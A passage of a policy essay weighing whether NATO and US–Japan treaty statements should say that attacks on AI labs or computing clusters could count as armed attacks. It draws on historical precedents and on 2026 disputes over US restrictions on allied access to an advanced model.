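The main NATO and US–Japan statements do not say that an attack on an AI lab could trigger the treaty. Allies could easily add a sentence saying so, as they have for cyberattacks, hybrid warfare and space. The host government would then not have to argue during a crisis that a company's computers matter to the alliance. Military planners would also have a reason to prepare for such an attack, which could raise the third factor as well as the second.

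If allies listed AI labs as covered by a treaty, an adversary might read the list as complete and conclude that chip factories or power stations were safer to attack. In a speech in January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but diplomats have been wary of such lists ever since.

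Labs are also hard to define, and any list would soon need revising because a company at the frontier this year may not be there next year. A company that expected military protection might spend less on its own security. The patron would also be promising to defend firms that compete with its own, in a field where it may want to keep its lead.

Staying vague preserves the patron's freedom, and NATO's general reasons for vagueness apply to labs too. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vagueness deters, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The generals were also clear about the kind of target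 and vague only about how much damage would be too much.

Allies could likewise say that destroying major AI computing clusters could amount to an armed attack, without giving a figure for the damage. Clusters are easier to define than labs and stay in one place, and destroying them does physical harm, the kind most governments already accept can count as an armed attack. Including the theft of model weights would be a mistake, because allies would either not intend to act on the statement or have to give up methods that some of them want to use.

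The disputes of 2026 over access to American models suggest that Washington might not agree even to a statement about clusters. In early June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that advances in AI were making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, and argued that they would be stronger working together. Later that month, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign users be cut off from Mythos 5, soon after the EU had negotiated access to it. The US government chose to control a powerful model rather than let allies defend themselves with it.

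That choice gives allies some evidence of American priorities, but it doesn't prove that the United States would abandon a lab under attack. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear weapons secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. Three years later, the United States joined NATO and went on to protect its allies with the same weapons whose secrets it had withheld. Allies would have more reason to worry if Washington refused to share intelligence about an intrusion at one of their labs, because sharing it would be a much smaller concession than lending them its best model.
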